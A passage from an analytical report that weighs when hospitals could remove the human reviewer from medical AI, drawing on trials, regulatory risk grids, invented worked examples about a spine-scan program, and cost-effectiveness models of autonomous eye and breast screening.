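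Other evidence is mixed. Physicians did much better with *RareLens* (2026), a model for rare diseases, but still worse than the model alone. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 52 clinical studies and, according to the summary in *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, found that teams of clinicians and AI outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected.

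On the other side, *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations* compared explanations about end-of-life care written by physicians, written by an AI, and drafted by an AI then revised by physicians. Health professionals gave high ratings for medical validity to 85% of the revised drafts, 65% of the physicians' texts and 53% of the AI's. This fits the older pattern, since the AI alone was no better than the physicians and the combination was better than either.

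*Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, by Emanuel and his co-authors, relies on research of this kind to warn that keeping a human in the loop may harm patients once AI alone is consistently better than humans alone. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) lists their reasons, one of which is that highly trained experts are especially prone to override advice they have been told is more accurate. It also notes that most of the evidence comes from simulated cases, and that two of the four co-authors have financial interests in medical AI. One runs Curai Health, and the other has invested in it and in OpenAI.

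The trials support a weaker claim, that adding a doctor often doesn't improve the average score of an AI that already outperforms doctors. An average score is a poor measure of rare disasters, and preventing those is the main purpose of a safety check. Six written cases are too few to show whether doctors would stop a dangerous recommendation that occurs once in a thousand.

### Different mistakes

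Even a reviewer who is less accurate than the AI can be useful if the two make different mistakes. Amoei and colleagues illustrate this with an invented audit of 1,000 cases, in which a clinician and an AI each give an answer without seeing the other's.

| | Cases |
|---|---|
| Only the clinician is wrong | 80 |
| Only the AI is wrong | 60 |
| Both are wrong | 15 |
| Both are right | 845 |

The AI makes 75 errors and the clinician makes 95, so the AI meets the error condition. But the clinician was right in 60 of the 75 cases the AI got wrong. If someone could always tell which of the two was right, only the 15 shared errors would remain. If the clinician always insisted on their own answer, there would be 95 errors. The benefit of the check depends almost entirely on how people handle the 140 cases in which exactly one of the two is wrong.

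Amoei and colleagues want an independent second clinician to settle disagreements. To beat the AI alone, the second clinician would have to choose correctly in more than 57% of those 140 cases, assuming nobody notices the shared errors. Disputed cases are probably harder than average, so a clinician who is right about 90% of the time overall may be right less often in these cases.

The 15 shared errors are also about twice the number expected by chance, which is 7 in 1,000 (9.5% of 7.5%, or 0.7%). Overlap like this is common when some cases are hard for everyone. Amoei and colleagues note that in mammography, lesions that radiologists find difficult are also difficult for AI.

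Zöller and colleagues compared physicians' and language models' answers on 2,133 written cases and found that a physician and a model differed more in their errors than two models did. UCSF CODEX's *Human-AI collaboratives improve DxEx* reports that combining one clinician's diagnoses with one model's was more accurate than using either alone.

It is hard to keep the two opinions independent. In the Everett trial, the developers told the AI to form its own view before considering the doctor's. When it answered second, it still gave every diagnosis on the doctor's list in 48% of the cases examined, compared with 3% when it answered first. A hospital could mistake this overlap for agreement between two independent opinions.

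### Losing the skill to check

Reviewers who rely on an AI for years may also become worse at the task they are checking. The evidence comes mainly from colonoscopy, where AI highlights possible growths on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues, whose work Sánchez describes, studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, these doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI.

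A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other explanations, such as a change in which patients got an examination without AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues planned their study in advance and got a different answer (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 2026). Thirteen Norwegian endoscopists did 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured how often the endoscopists found a polyp at least 5 mm across.

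| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The study detected no loss of skill in either group. The inexperienced group's higher rate at the end mostly reflects which doctors did the examinations, and the increase disappeared once the team adjusted for differences between doctors. For the experienced group, the data are consistent with anything from a 24% fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12% rise. The Polish study reported a 31% fall in the odds of finding an adenoma. A loss that large looks unlikely in the experienced Norwegian group, but a smaller one is possible. The AI also didn't help the experienced Norwegians while they had it, and they may never have come to depend on it.

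The effect might even be the opposite for trainees. In a study of six endoscopists, those who had trained with AI did better at later colonoscopies without it (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*).

Loss of skill is therefore a plausible risk, though the evidence is mixed. If it happens, it weakens the check. Suppose the reviewer in the first example became a fifth worse at spotting errors, about the same relative drop as in Poland. They would catch 8 of the AI's 20 errors instead of 10, and the hospital would have about 27 errors instead of 25. The paperwork wouldn't show the decline, because the same person would still be signing every report. Removing the reviewer would keep the hospital from relying on a check that has stopped working, but it wouldn't preserve the skill, and fewer people could take over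 if the AI failed.

### Price's argument

The legal scholar Nicholson Price thinks policymakers rely far too much on clinicians to keep medical AI safe. *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (Price, 2025) argues that regulators and hospitals leave much of this work to whichever provider is in the room, and that providers are poorly prepared for it. In an interview with Michigan Law, Price divides the problem into two parts.

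Clinicians are often ineffective at checking AI results. Many don't have time to double-check, automation bias leads them to defer to a system that is usually right, and many trained before anyone taught doctors how medical AI goes wrong.

Specialists who could check the AI's results are often unavailable. One of AI's main attractions is that it could bring specialist care to people who can't reach a specialist. If a program does an ophthalmologist's work but an ophthalmologist has to confirm every answer, patients without an ophthalmologist are no better off. A clinic could ask a nurse or general doctor to check the answers instead, but they would probably catch fewer of the program's errors.

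Toro-Tobon (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, describes an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid nodule harmless after an AI has flagged it as probably cancerous. Accepting the flag may lead to a needless biopsy, but overruling it means writing a justification, reassuring the patient, and taking the blame if the nodule turns out to be cancerous. Doctors in this position may go along with false alarms they would otherwise have dismissed. Abulibdeh (2026), in *Who's really in the loop?*, calls the human check more symbolic reassurance than real protection.

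Some failures are also invisible to a person who sees one patient at a time. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, a program that warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, before anyone independent had evaluated it. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and about 88% of its alerts were false. Sánchez points out that clinicians had routinely received these alerts without anyone recognising how poor they were. A doctor can tell that one alert is wrong but can't count the sepsis patients for whom no alert came.

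Price's argument is strongest against the assumption that a clinician's presence makes an AI safe. It doesn't follow that hospitals should usually remove the clinician, and Price doesn't claim that they should. He expects humans to remain in many loops for a long time, though he accepts that sometimes there will be no human in the loop. Where there is one, he wants hospitals to decide what that person is there to do, help them do it, and monitor how well the human and the AI perform together.

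### Designing a better check

Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen agree that a clinician's involvement is not enough, but set out four conditions under which it could work. According to Duke Health's summary, *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, the clinician needs knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge its recommendations, and the practical ability to intervene.

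A radiologist who checks Spine AI would need to know, for example, that the developers never tested it on patients with scoliosis. The radiologist would also need the authority to change a grade without having to defend the decision to a manager. To be able to intervene, the radiologist would have to check the report before it could reach the surgeon.

Time is the hardest of these to provide. In the developers' experiment, radiologists took about a minute per scan with Spine AI and two to four and a half minutes without it. If a careful check requires grading the scan from scratch, most of the time saved disappears. If a hospital allows only one minute, the check is quicker but may mostly confirm the program's result.

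There is fairly good evidence that design matters. Doctors gained much more from AI in the Everett trial than in the Goh trial, which used similar cases and the same scoring but different participants. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports a radiology experiment in which the format of the AI's advice had a large effect overall, though physicians who received a plain answer or a list of possible diagnoses did not do significantly better than those with no AI.

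It is less clear whether clinicians should see the AI's answer before or after making their own judgement. Amoei and colleagues want clinicians to record their own judgement first, which should protect them from automation bias. Yet in the Everett trial, doctors who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI was right most of the time in that trial, so its influence helped them. But a human check is meant to catch the AI's errors, and in those cases seeing its answer first could make doctors do worse.

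Reviewers probably also need to find out whether their overrides were correct. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reexamines the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, and argues that how well people work with AI depends heavily on whether they have a chance to learn. A radiologist who overrules a program and never hears what happened to the patient can't learn when to trust the program.

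A reviewer could have everything the four conditions require and still overturn too many correct results. The only way to find out is to measure *c* and *w*, which takes many cases. If a hospital audited 1,000 cases and found that its reviewers had removed 10 errors and added 15, the 95% confidence interval for the net effect would run from about 5 fewer errors to 15 more. With the same proportions, it would need nearly 4,000 cases to be confident that the review was adding errors. Severe errors are rarer, so measuring the effect on those would take many more. According to Amoei and colleagues, no hospital has yet published even the basic table of who was wrong on which of its own cases.

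## How can the harm from an error be judged low?

A hospital can know how often its AI errs, and how many of those errors a reviewer would catch, without knowing how much the rest harm patients. The harm condition covers this by requiring that the risk to patients be low "in the event of an error", as Muyskens and colleagues word it. Judging that risk means assuming that the AI has already made a mistake and considering what happens next.

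The low-harm condition matters even when the AI appears to make no more errors than the experts it replaces. The AI's error rate is only an estimate, and it may be wrong or go out of date. If the errors are mild, patients come to little harm even when a hospital has overrated its AI. Removing a person can also change what happens after an error, even if the number of errors stays the same.

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF, 2025), a voluntary group of national regulators, notes that experts don't broadly agree on how to estimate the probability that software will fail. It suggests assuming the software will fail, by setting that probability to 1, and then using other factors to estimate how likely harm is.

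### The parts of harm

The harm from a type of error depends on how often it occurs, whether somebody catches it in time, how severe the result is, and whether doctors can reverse that result. Reversibility is easy to overlook. *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (Aránguiz Dias, Jafari et al., 2026) reports interviews with 20 developers, clinicians and researchers in the United States. One of them, a professor of medicine, thought that a moderate error rate might be tolerable in primary care, where follow-up visits let doctors change course, but would be unacceptable in an emergency room, where decisions are often irreversible.

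Expected harm per patient combines these parts:

H = Σ fᵢ × sᵢ × uᵢ

For each type of error *i*, *f* is the probability that it occurs, *s* is the severity of the harm if nobody catches it, and *u* is the probability that nobody catches it in time. An error that causes permanent harm has a higher *s*. If the harm soon becomes permanent, *u* is also higher, because there is less time for a later check to catch the error.

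The invented program from the start of this report missed 10 cases of stenosis and raised 180 false alarms among 1,000 patients. Severity is in points, where one point is the harm of a wasted appointment. The severities and the chances that an error goes uncaught are also invented.

| Error | Number per 1,000 patients | Severity if uncaught | Chance of going uncaught | Expected harm (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
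| Missed stenosis | 10 | 20 | 60% | 120 |
| False alarm | 180 | 10 | 5% | 90 |
| Total | 190 | | | 210 |

False alarms are 18 times as common as misses but do less harm, because the surgeon stops nearly all of them. If surgeons come to rely on the program's report, and the chance that an error goes uncaught rises to 90% for misses and 20% for false alarms, the expected harm rises from 210 points to 540, even though the program is no less accurate.

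The formula omits the harm that caught errors can still do. Muyskens and colleagues think the biggest risk from overdiagnosis is probably unnecessary spending on more scans. If each of the 171 false alarms that the surgeon catches still wastes one appointment, they add 171 points, almost twice as many as the uncaught ones add.

Developers rarely weight errors by the harm they cause. Haimerl and Reich (2025), in *Risk-based evaluation of machine learning-based classification methods used for medical devices*, examined 30 recent papers on medical AI that sorts patients into two groups, and found only one that did. They also simulated a program whose developers chose its threshold as if misses and false alarms contributed equally to the total risk. When one actually contributed ten times as much as the other, the total risk was up to 196% higher than with the best threshold, or almost three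 times as high.

Haimerl and Reich use scenarios to show that the same error rates can be safe or dangerous. A missed case is very serious if the disease soon becomes untreatable, less serious if another test is likely to find it, and even less serious if the disease develops slowly. A false alarm is serious if the next step is a biopsy.

### The grids that regulators and engineers use

IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device* (2014) offers a simpler tool that sorts software from Category I (lowest impact) to Category IV (highest), based on how serious the patient's condition is and how far the output determines care. The US FDA's *Global Approach to Software as a Medical Device* reproduces this tool.

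| Condition | Output treats or diagnoses | Output drives care | Output informs care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

Software "drives" care if it guides the next test or treatment, for example by helping a doctor reach a diagnosis. It "informs" care if it won't trigger any action soon. A condition is critical if accurate or timely action is vital to avoid death, long-term disability or another serious decline. A condition is non-serious if it progresses slowly and predictably and needs only minor treatment, normally without invasive procedures.

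Stenosis often progresses slowly, but spinal surgery is invasive and not minor, so "serious" seems to fit better. With a radiologist in the loop, Spine AI would be in Category II because it helps the radiologist make the diagnosis. If it made the diagnosis itself, it would probably move to Category III, even if its accuracy stayed the same.

The grid ranks software but doesn't set a level at which the human can be removed from the loop. IMDRF has since added more factors, including how autonomous the software is and whether it is a "single-point failure", meaning that its failure alone could cause the harm. IMDRF also says that risk should be categorised before any safeguards are added. Muyskens and colleagues instead count a safeguard when they call the risk low partly because a surgeon sees the patient afterwards, although the surgeon is arguably a normal part of care and not an added safeguard.

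Engineers more often use a matrix of probability and severity, which comes from the practice of applying ISO 14971, the international standard for medical device risk management. According to the Johner Institute, a consultancy, each side of the matrix typically has three to seven levels, and the manufacturer colours each cell to show whether it accepts that risk. Haimerl and Reich describe a version in which the manufacturer must reduce any risk in the red area before selling the device.

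In *Normalized risk-based evaluation of machine learning–based classification models*, Wiggerthale, Haimerl and Reich (2026) treat risk as probability multiplied by severity and note that neighbouring levels are often a factor of ten apart. The table shows what this implies for 10,000 patients.

| Probability of harm | Minor (1 point) | Serious (10 points) | Catastrophic (100 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
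| 1 in 100 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 10 | 100 |

The three cells on the diagonal that contain 100 count as equal risks, so one catastrophe counts as much as 100 minor harms. The Johner Institute considers it a breach of ISO 14971 to multiply the two numbers and accept everything below a cut-off. A manufacturer that judges each cell separately can accept the 100 minor harms and refuse the catastrophe.

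The standard, ISO's *Medical devices* (2019), requires manufacturers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't specify an acceptable level. Manufacturers must also judge the total remaining risk, for which they can use different criteria, because fifty risks that are each acceptable may be unacceptable together. The standard doesn't cover the decision to use a device in a particular clinical procedure, so a hospital will have to decide for itself what counts as "low" risk from Spine AI.

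### Does a wrong spine reading do little harm?

Muyskens and colleagues expect the surgeon and the other steps before an operation to catch most wrong readings. They also think a mistake about stenosis matters less than one about heart failure, because stenosis isn't life-threatening.

In rare cases, spinal stenosis can disable a patient. The nerves at the bottom of the spinal canal, known as the cauda equina, serve the legs, bladder, bowel and genitals. Severe compression of these nerves can cause cauda equina syndrome. *Expediting the Management of Suspected Cauda Equina Syndrome (CES)* lists spinal stenosis and herniated discs as its most common causes. *A comparison of available guidelines for the detection of cauda equina syndrome* warns that the syndrome can cause severe, irreversible disability if doctors don't detect and treat it. In these patients, a missed stenosis is a critical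 error by the regulators' definition, which includes long-term disability as well as death.

The syndrome is rare. *Let's Be Honest*, a review of malpractice cases, gives an estimate of fewer than 1 in 2,000 patients who seek care for severe low back pain. At that rate, Singapore's 67,000 lumbar scans a year would include at most about 33 patients with the syndrome. A program that missed 3% of them (an invented rate) would miss about one a year. The true number could be higher, because doctors order scans for patients they are already worried about.

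Symptoms such as numbness around the groin or trouble passing urine should alert a doctor regardless of the report, but doctors often recognise the syndrome late. *Expediting the Management* cites a study in which diagnosis was delayed by nine days on average, and physicians accounted for 83% of the delay. In *Recurring Paralysis and a Race Against Time*, Priya, Thiruneelakantan and colleagues (2025) point out that the syndrome can also develop gradually and resemble ordinary stenosis, so a patient in the early stages might be on the routine list.

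A hospital could deal with much of this risk by sending every scan for suspected cauda equina syndrome to a radiologist. If the program made those diagnoses alone, it would belong in Category IV, because IMDRF assigns software with several uses to the highest category among them.

Most missed cases of severe stenosis would do less harm than this. The patient might spend months in pain, be treated for the wrong problem, or lose income because they can't walk far. These harms are often reversible but not trivial, and the published agreement scores don't show how common they would be. The developers merged the four grades into two, so grading a severe narrowing as normal counted the same as grading a moderate one as mild.

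### Is the surgeon an independent check?

Surgeons have information that the program lacks, such as where the pain is and what makes it worse. If the report describes a normal spine but the patient has typical symptoms of stenosis, a careful surgeon will look at the scan again. The surgeon's examination is independent of the program, so it can expose an error even if the surgeon trusts the report.

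This works less well when the symptoms fit the mistake. People rarely have a lumbar scan unless something hurts. If a patient's leg pain comes from a bad hip, and the program wrongly reports a narrowed spine, the pain will seem to confirm the report. If the pain does come from a narrowed spine, and the program reports the spine as normal, the surgeon may look for the cause elsewhere.

Surgeons also have more reason to study the scans of patients they are about to operate on than of patients they are about to send home. Before operating, they have to decide where to cut, so they are likely to find out if a reported narrowing isn't there. The later steps that Muyskens and colleagues rely on are therefore mostly steps towards surgery, and patients with a missed narrowing may never reach them.

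Muyskens and colleagues acknowledge that people may "overtrust" AI and cite research in which physicians, especially novices, relied on it too much. People can overtrust measurements too, although the paper considers this worry misplaced for a measuring tool like Spine AI. Few doctors recheck a blood test result by hand, and a surgeon who gets hundreds of correct spine reports may also stop checking them because of automation bias.

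A hospital could estimate *u* in the formula by recording how often surgeons open the images before reading the report, and how often they notice wrong grades planted in practice cases. Without such figures, *u* is a guess. If surgeons rarely look at the images, the program is close to a single point of failure for patients whose symptoms don't reveal the mistake.

### One fault in every hospital

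So far the calculation has treated each patient separately, so it leaves out the danger of one error harming many patients at once. Suppose 100 hospitals each have their own radiologists, and each hospital has a 1% chance per year of a serious lapse that harms 50 patients. On average, these lapses harm 50 patients a year across all the hospitals. Now suppose all 100 hospitals use the same program, which has a 1% chance per year of a fault that harms 50 patients at every hospital. The average is still 50 patients a year, but when the fault occurs, it harms 5,000 patients in a single year.

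The bad year could be worse than one would expect from the total, because the hospitals would have to recall and re-examine thousands of people at once, with no unaffected hospital to help. The underlying cause is that manufacturers can copy software widely and send out updates quickly and in bulk, as IMDRF noted in 2014. Its later document adds that software may change throughout its service life, and RAPS (2025), a society for regulatory professionals, highlights the document's reminder to reassess the risk after updates.

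Shared software has an advantage too. If a fault causes one extra miss a month in each of 100 hospitals, no single hospital is likely to notice, but the 100 extra misses would stand out if someone pooled the reports. The manufacturer could then correct the fault everywhere.

*The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* (Shojaei, Yakar and colleagues, 2026) considers how European law might apply to a program that clears low-risk prostate MRI scans by itself and sends the rest to radiologists. If several of the cleared patients turn out to have significant cancer, the hospital should report the cluster as a suspected serious incident. If the cause is one scanner setting, the hospital may need to stop the program from clearing scans made with that setting until the manufacturer has fixed the problem.

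The EU's medical device law also requires manufacturers to report significant increases in minor incidents, which may be early signs of a larger fault. Shojaei and colleagues found no equivalent duty in the EU's AI Act. Both kinds of report depend on somebody learning that the program was wrong, but nobody would look at a cleared scan again unless the patient's condition raised suspicion. Shojaei and colleagues therefore suggest rereading a random sample of cleared scans.

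### Small errors that stay in the record

An error too minor to worry about on its own can also do harm if it persists. One person Aránguiz Dias and colleagues interviewed said that many start-ups build AI for billing and insurance approvals because mistakes there seldom threaten patients. Notes about a patient's history may be riskier than they look. The head of one healthcare AI company warned that putting AI-written histories straight into permanent records would eventually lead to terrible mistakes because of their sheer number.

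Suppose an AI writes up each visit and has a 0.5% chance of adding a lasting false fact, such as an allergy the patient doesn't have. A patient with a long-term illness might have 100 visits in ten years. The chance that their record contains at least one false fact by then is

1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

Each false fact may affect many later decisions. A doctor might avoid the best antibiotic for years because of the supposed allergy, and another AI might read the note and repeat the mistake in a summary. Similarly, a wrong grade on a spine scan could become the baseline for judging whether the patient's spine had deteriorated.

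Aránguiz Dias and colleagues recommend weighting errors by how long they persist in the record. In the formula, an error that influences ten decisions would be roughly ten times as severe as one that influences a single decision, unless somebody corrects it along the way. Their evidence is the opinion of 20 people, not a count of injured patients, so it supports the concern but doesn't show how large the harm is.

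### Can small gains outweigh a rare catastrophe?

Suppose an autonomous program spares each of 100,000 patients an appointment, a benefit worth one point per patient. It also makes one catastrophic error that a radiologist would have avoided, causing 10,000 points of harm. In total, patients gain 100,000 points and lose 10,000.

On the expected-value view, the hospital should use the program. Doctors already accept similar trades when they prescribe common drugs that very occasionally kill someone. Refusing the trade also does harm, but that harm is harder to see because it is spread thinly over many people. Radiologists make catastrophic errors too, so the example includes only the extra one.

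Others think a hospital should first rule out any program whose chance of causing a catastrophe is above some limit, and compare expected harm only among those that remain. The person who is left disabled doesn't get the 100,000 saved appointments, and it is questionable whether any number of small conveniences for other people can make up for the disability.

Uncertainty about the rate of catastrophes is a more practical reason for a ceiling. If a hospital observes *n* cases without a catastrophe, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). After 10,000 such cases, it could be 3 in 10,000. At 10,000 points per catastrophe, that would be an expected loss of 3 points per patient, three times the gain. The favourable sum assumes a lower rate, and the hospital would need more than 30,000 cases without a catastrophe before it could be reasonably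 confident that patients gained on balance.

A sensible ceiling has to be a probability of disaster above zero, and the hospital should apply it to both the AI and the radiologists. A ceiling of zero would be unworkable, because any system that reads scans, including one staffed entirely by radiologists, will eventually contribute to a disaster. It would also be unfair to hold the AI to a limit that the radiologists don't meet.

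Haimerl and Reich explain that EU law requires manufacturers to reduce risks as far as they can without worsening the balance of benefit and risk, and that the benefits must then outweigh the remaining risks. ISO recognises that people judge a risk not only by its probability and severity, but also by whether it seems involuntary, avoidable or man-made. Some schemes keep the most dangerous cases away from the AI. Utah, for example, excludes certain drugs from its pilot of automated prescription renewals.

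A hospital could treat Spine AI the same way. It could keep a radiologist for any patient with signs of cauda equina syndrome, where one miss may cause irreversible harm, and use expected harm to decide about the other patients. For these other patients, the harm condition is plausibly met, provided the hospital has measured how often surgeons catch a missed narrowing.

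## How large must the benefits be, and who receives them?

The benefit condition requires that patients gain a lot from the removal of the radiologist, even if the AI makes few errors and they do little harm. Muyskens and colleagues base their case for it on opportunity cost, the benefit that patients lose when a hospital keeps the human check. In some places, they write, patients wait months for a diagnosis, which can affect their prognosis and income. In others, the backlog means that nobody ever reads some scans, so the choice for those scans is between a machine's reading and none.

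### When the alternative is no reading

Suppose (with invented numbers) that 1,000 people with stenosis have a scan. The hospital's radiologists only have time to read 60% of the scans, and they detect 97% of the cases in those. An AI reads every scan and detects 95% of cases.

share of cases found = share of scans read × sensitivity

Radiologists: 0.60 × 0.97 = 58%

AI: 1.00 × 0.95 = 95%

The AI fails the error condition because it misses 5% of the cases in the scans it reads, while the radiologists miss 3%. But it finds 950 cases, compared with the radiologists' 582, because it reads more scans. The radiologists would find more cases than the AI only if they could read more than about 98% of the scans. A large enough benefit can therefore justify removing the human even when the AI fails the error condition.

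The gap would be smaller if the radiologists chose which scans to read. If they picked the most worrying 60%, and these included 85% of the cases, they would find 82% of all cases. If the hospital instead kept the radiologists on the scans they already read and gave the AI only the rest, together they would find 96%, slightly more than the AI alone. So the argument is stronger for giving the AI scans that nobody would otherwise read than for taking scans away from radiologists who have time for them.

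In rich countries, long waits are more common than scans that are never read. Nash and colleagues cite an estimate that 330,000 X-rays in the UK are waiting more than 30 days for a report. To see how long a wait has to be before it outweighs a small loss of accuracy, suppose that 100 people have stenosis and the sensitivities are the same as before. Anyone whose stenosis is missed gets a diagnosis two years later. With the AI, 95 people get an immediate diagnosis and five wait 24 months, which is 120 months in total. If the radiologists take *w* months to report, all 100 people wait *w* months and three wait another 24, which is 100*w* + 72 months in total. The AI does better if *w* is more than about half a month. With a four-month backlog, it cuts the total from 472 months to 120. With a one-week backlog, the radiologists do slightly better.

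### Scanners, surgeons and the size of the problem

Reading scans faster doesn't help a patient who can't get a scan, and it helps less if nobody can treat what the scan shows. Muyskens and colleagues concede that poorer countries may lack MRI machines or surgeons. If a region's surgeons can operate on 200 people a year, finding 950 cases instead of 582 won't increase the number of operations, though it may help them choose whom to treat first.

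Stenosis is a less extreme case because many patients don't need surgery. According to Katz, Zimmerman and colleagues (2022), the first treatments are changes in activity, painkillers and physical therapy, and surgery may be an option only for selected patients whose symptoms continue. A diagnosis can therefore be useful without a surgeon. But a doctor can often start these treatments before anyone reads the scan, so a faster report may make little difference to many patients.

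Muyskens and colleagues mistakenly claim that 11% of the world's population has stenosis. They seem to have misread Katz and colleagues, who give 11% as the share of older adults in the United States who have it. The worldwide figure of 103 million people is still large, but the benefit of automation depends on how many of them have a scan and then wait for somebody to read it.

### Could a distant radiologist read the scans?

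If the teleradiology that Nakamura and colleagues recommend can deliver a report within a day at an affordable price, removing the human would add little benefit.

Britain's National Health Service (NHS) paid private teleradiology companies £241 million in 2025, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *NHS spent £1.4B on radiologist shortage fixes in 5 years*, yet nearly one million scan results in England took more than a month. Teleradiology hasn't cleared the backlog, though the waits would presumably have been longer without it.

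Murphy, in *Health system 'hemorrhages' $280M on radiologist outsourcing in 1 year*, reports that 86% of NHS providers have expressed concern about the quality of outsourced reports, and that about as many say their own radiologists need to double-check them. These figures don't measure how many of the reports are wrong. The Royal College of Radiologists, whose workforce census supplied the spending figures, argues that the NHS should train more radiologists instead of outsourcing, which would address the shortage directly but take years.

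In Africa, the evidence comes mostly from small services. The review that Nakamura and colleagues cite, *Evaluation of Current and Former Teleradiology Systems in Africa*, includes one study with a mean response time of 6.1 hours and another from Malawi in which teleradiology changed the patient's care in almost a quarter of cases. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières ran a similar service, but four radiologists handled 90% of its cases, and *Teleradiology Usage and User Satisfaction with the Telemedicine System* warns that this could become a problem if demand grew. In *Barriers and Facilitators Experienced During the Implementation of Web-Based Teleradiology System*, staff in Ethiopia said that reports were sometimes late because of radiologists' workload and because nobody clearly owned the system.

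Teleradiology distributes radiologists' time better but doesn't add to it. It is a good answer to Muyskens and colleagues where the number of scans is modest, but a weaker one where a country has far more scans than it can pay radiologists anywhere to read.

### Trials of autonomous eye screening

Randomised trials of AI that screens for diabetic eye disease provide some of the best direct evidence that removing the human can benefit patients. Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, randomly assigned 164 people aged 8 to 21 with diabetes to two groups. One group had their eyes photographed at their diabetes clinic and got a result from the AI during the visit. The other group got a referral to an eye-care provider and an explanation of why the examination mattered. Within six months, all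 81 people in the AI group had completed an examination, compared with 18 of 82 (22%) in the referral group.

The trial's second result is less impressive than it looks. Of the 25 people the AI flagged, 16 (64%) later saw an eye-care provider. Wolf and colleagues compare this with 22% in the other group, but that 22% is the same 18 people as before, and nobody had told them anything was wrong. A specialist who reviewed the photographs put the AI's specificity at 78.9% and found no missed cases, which implies that about 15 of the 25 flags were false alarms. Still, the two groups made a similar number of visits to eye-care providers, and everyone in the AI group had been screened.

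Much of this benefit may have come from having a camera in the diabetes clinic. A clinic could also send its photographs to a human grader, and Wolf and colleagues say future studies should compare this with AI grading. A trial in Rwanda came closer to isolating the effect of speed. Some patients with signs of eye disease got the AI's result immediately, while others were told three to five days later, after a human had graded their photographs. In the first group, 51.5% went to their follow-up appointment, compared with 39.6% in the second.

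Leigh, Sherrington and colleagues (2026), in *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways*, reviewed this trial, Wolf's and four other studies. AI screening raised attendance by 37 to 42 percentage points compared with referring everyone with diabetes, but by only 12 to 24 points compared with human grading. Some programmes also added reminders or phone calls, so the increase can't all be attributed to AI. Leigh and colleagues point out that a human grader could give immediate results too. But the clinic would need one available whenever a patient came in, which is difficult where graders are scarce.

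*Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial* (Abramoff, Whitestone and colleagues, 2023) tested how autonomous AI affected specialists' time at an eye clinic in Bangladesh that had more patients than it could see. On 51 days, patients whom the AI cleared could go home without seeing a specialist. On another 54 days, everyone saw a specialist as usual. The clinic completed 1.59 visits by people with diabetes per specialist hour on the AI days, about 40% more than the 1.14 it completed on the other days.

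The specialists saw about 1.12 people with diabetes per hour on days with and without the AI, and the increase came from the 331 patients whom the AI cleared alone. But the AI changed whom the specialists saw. On AI days, they had time for 695 people with diabetes who weren't eligible for AI screening, for example because they had symptoms, compared with 421 on the other days. This benefit required removing the human, because a specialist who had to confirm every all-clear would have had less time for these patients.

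The trial measured completed visits rather than health. The clinic did not schedule more treatments for diabetic eye disease on days with the AI (0.61 a day) than on days without it (0.70). Only three specialists took part, and at least one author is affiliated with the AI's maker, Digital Diagnostics. The result is still good evidence that autonomous screening can free scarce specialists to see other patients, but it doesn't show that fewer people lost their sight.

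### What AI-only breast screening would cost

Nobody has measured the long-term benefits of letting an AI read every mammogram, so economists have to model them. They usually count health in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year in perfect health. Goh, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore*, simulated 10,000 women from the age of 50, with 40% attending screening. (This is a different Goh from the one whose trial gave doctors GPT-4.)

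| | Two radiologists | One radiologist and AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per mammogram | S$110 | S$97.50 | S$80 |
| False alarms | 1,761 | 1,225 | 4,096 |
| Cancers missed at screening | 144 | 131 | 85 |
| Total cost | S$19.18 million | S$18.86 million | S$20.53 million |
| QALYs gained over two radiologists | – | 15.9 | 72.0 |

Screening with AI alone costs the least per mammogram, S$30 less than with two radiologists, but it has the highest total cost because the programme has to follow up more than twice as many false alarms. The AI's specificity affected the result more than any other number in the model.

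Goh and colleagues' figures give some support to removing the radiologist, though they prefer to keep one, partly because of these false alarms. Compared with one radiologist and AI, AI alone costs about S$1.67 million more and gains 56 QALYs. That is about S$29,700 per QALY, below their limit for good value of about S$50,000. By that standard, AI alone is the best option, though the model doesn't fully include the worry and inconvenience of false alarms, which could change the result.

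A British model produces a different ranking, with AI alone as the best value. Hill and Roadevin (2026), in *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection*, estimate that replacing one of two readers with AI would save £31 over the lifetime of each woman invited, and that replacing both would save £160. But the estimated health gain from AI alone is only 0.00009 QALYs per woman, or about 47 minutes of perfect health, and the 95% confidence interval includes a loss.

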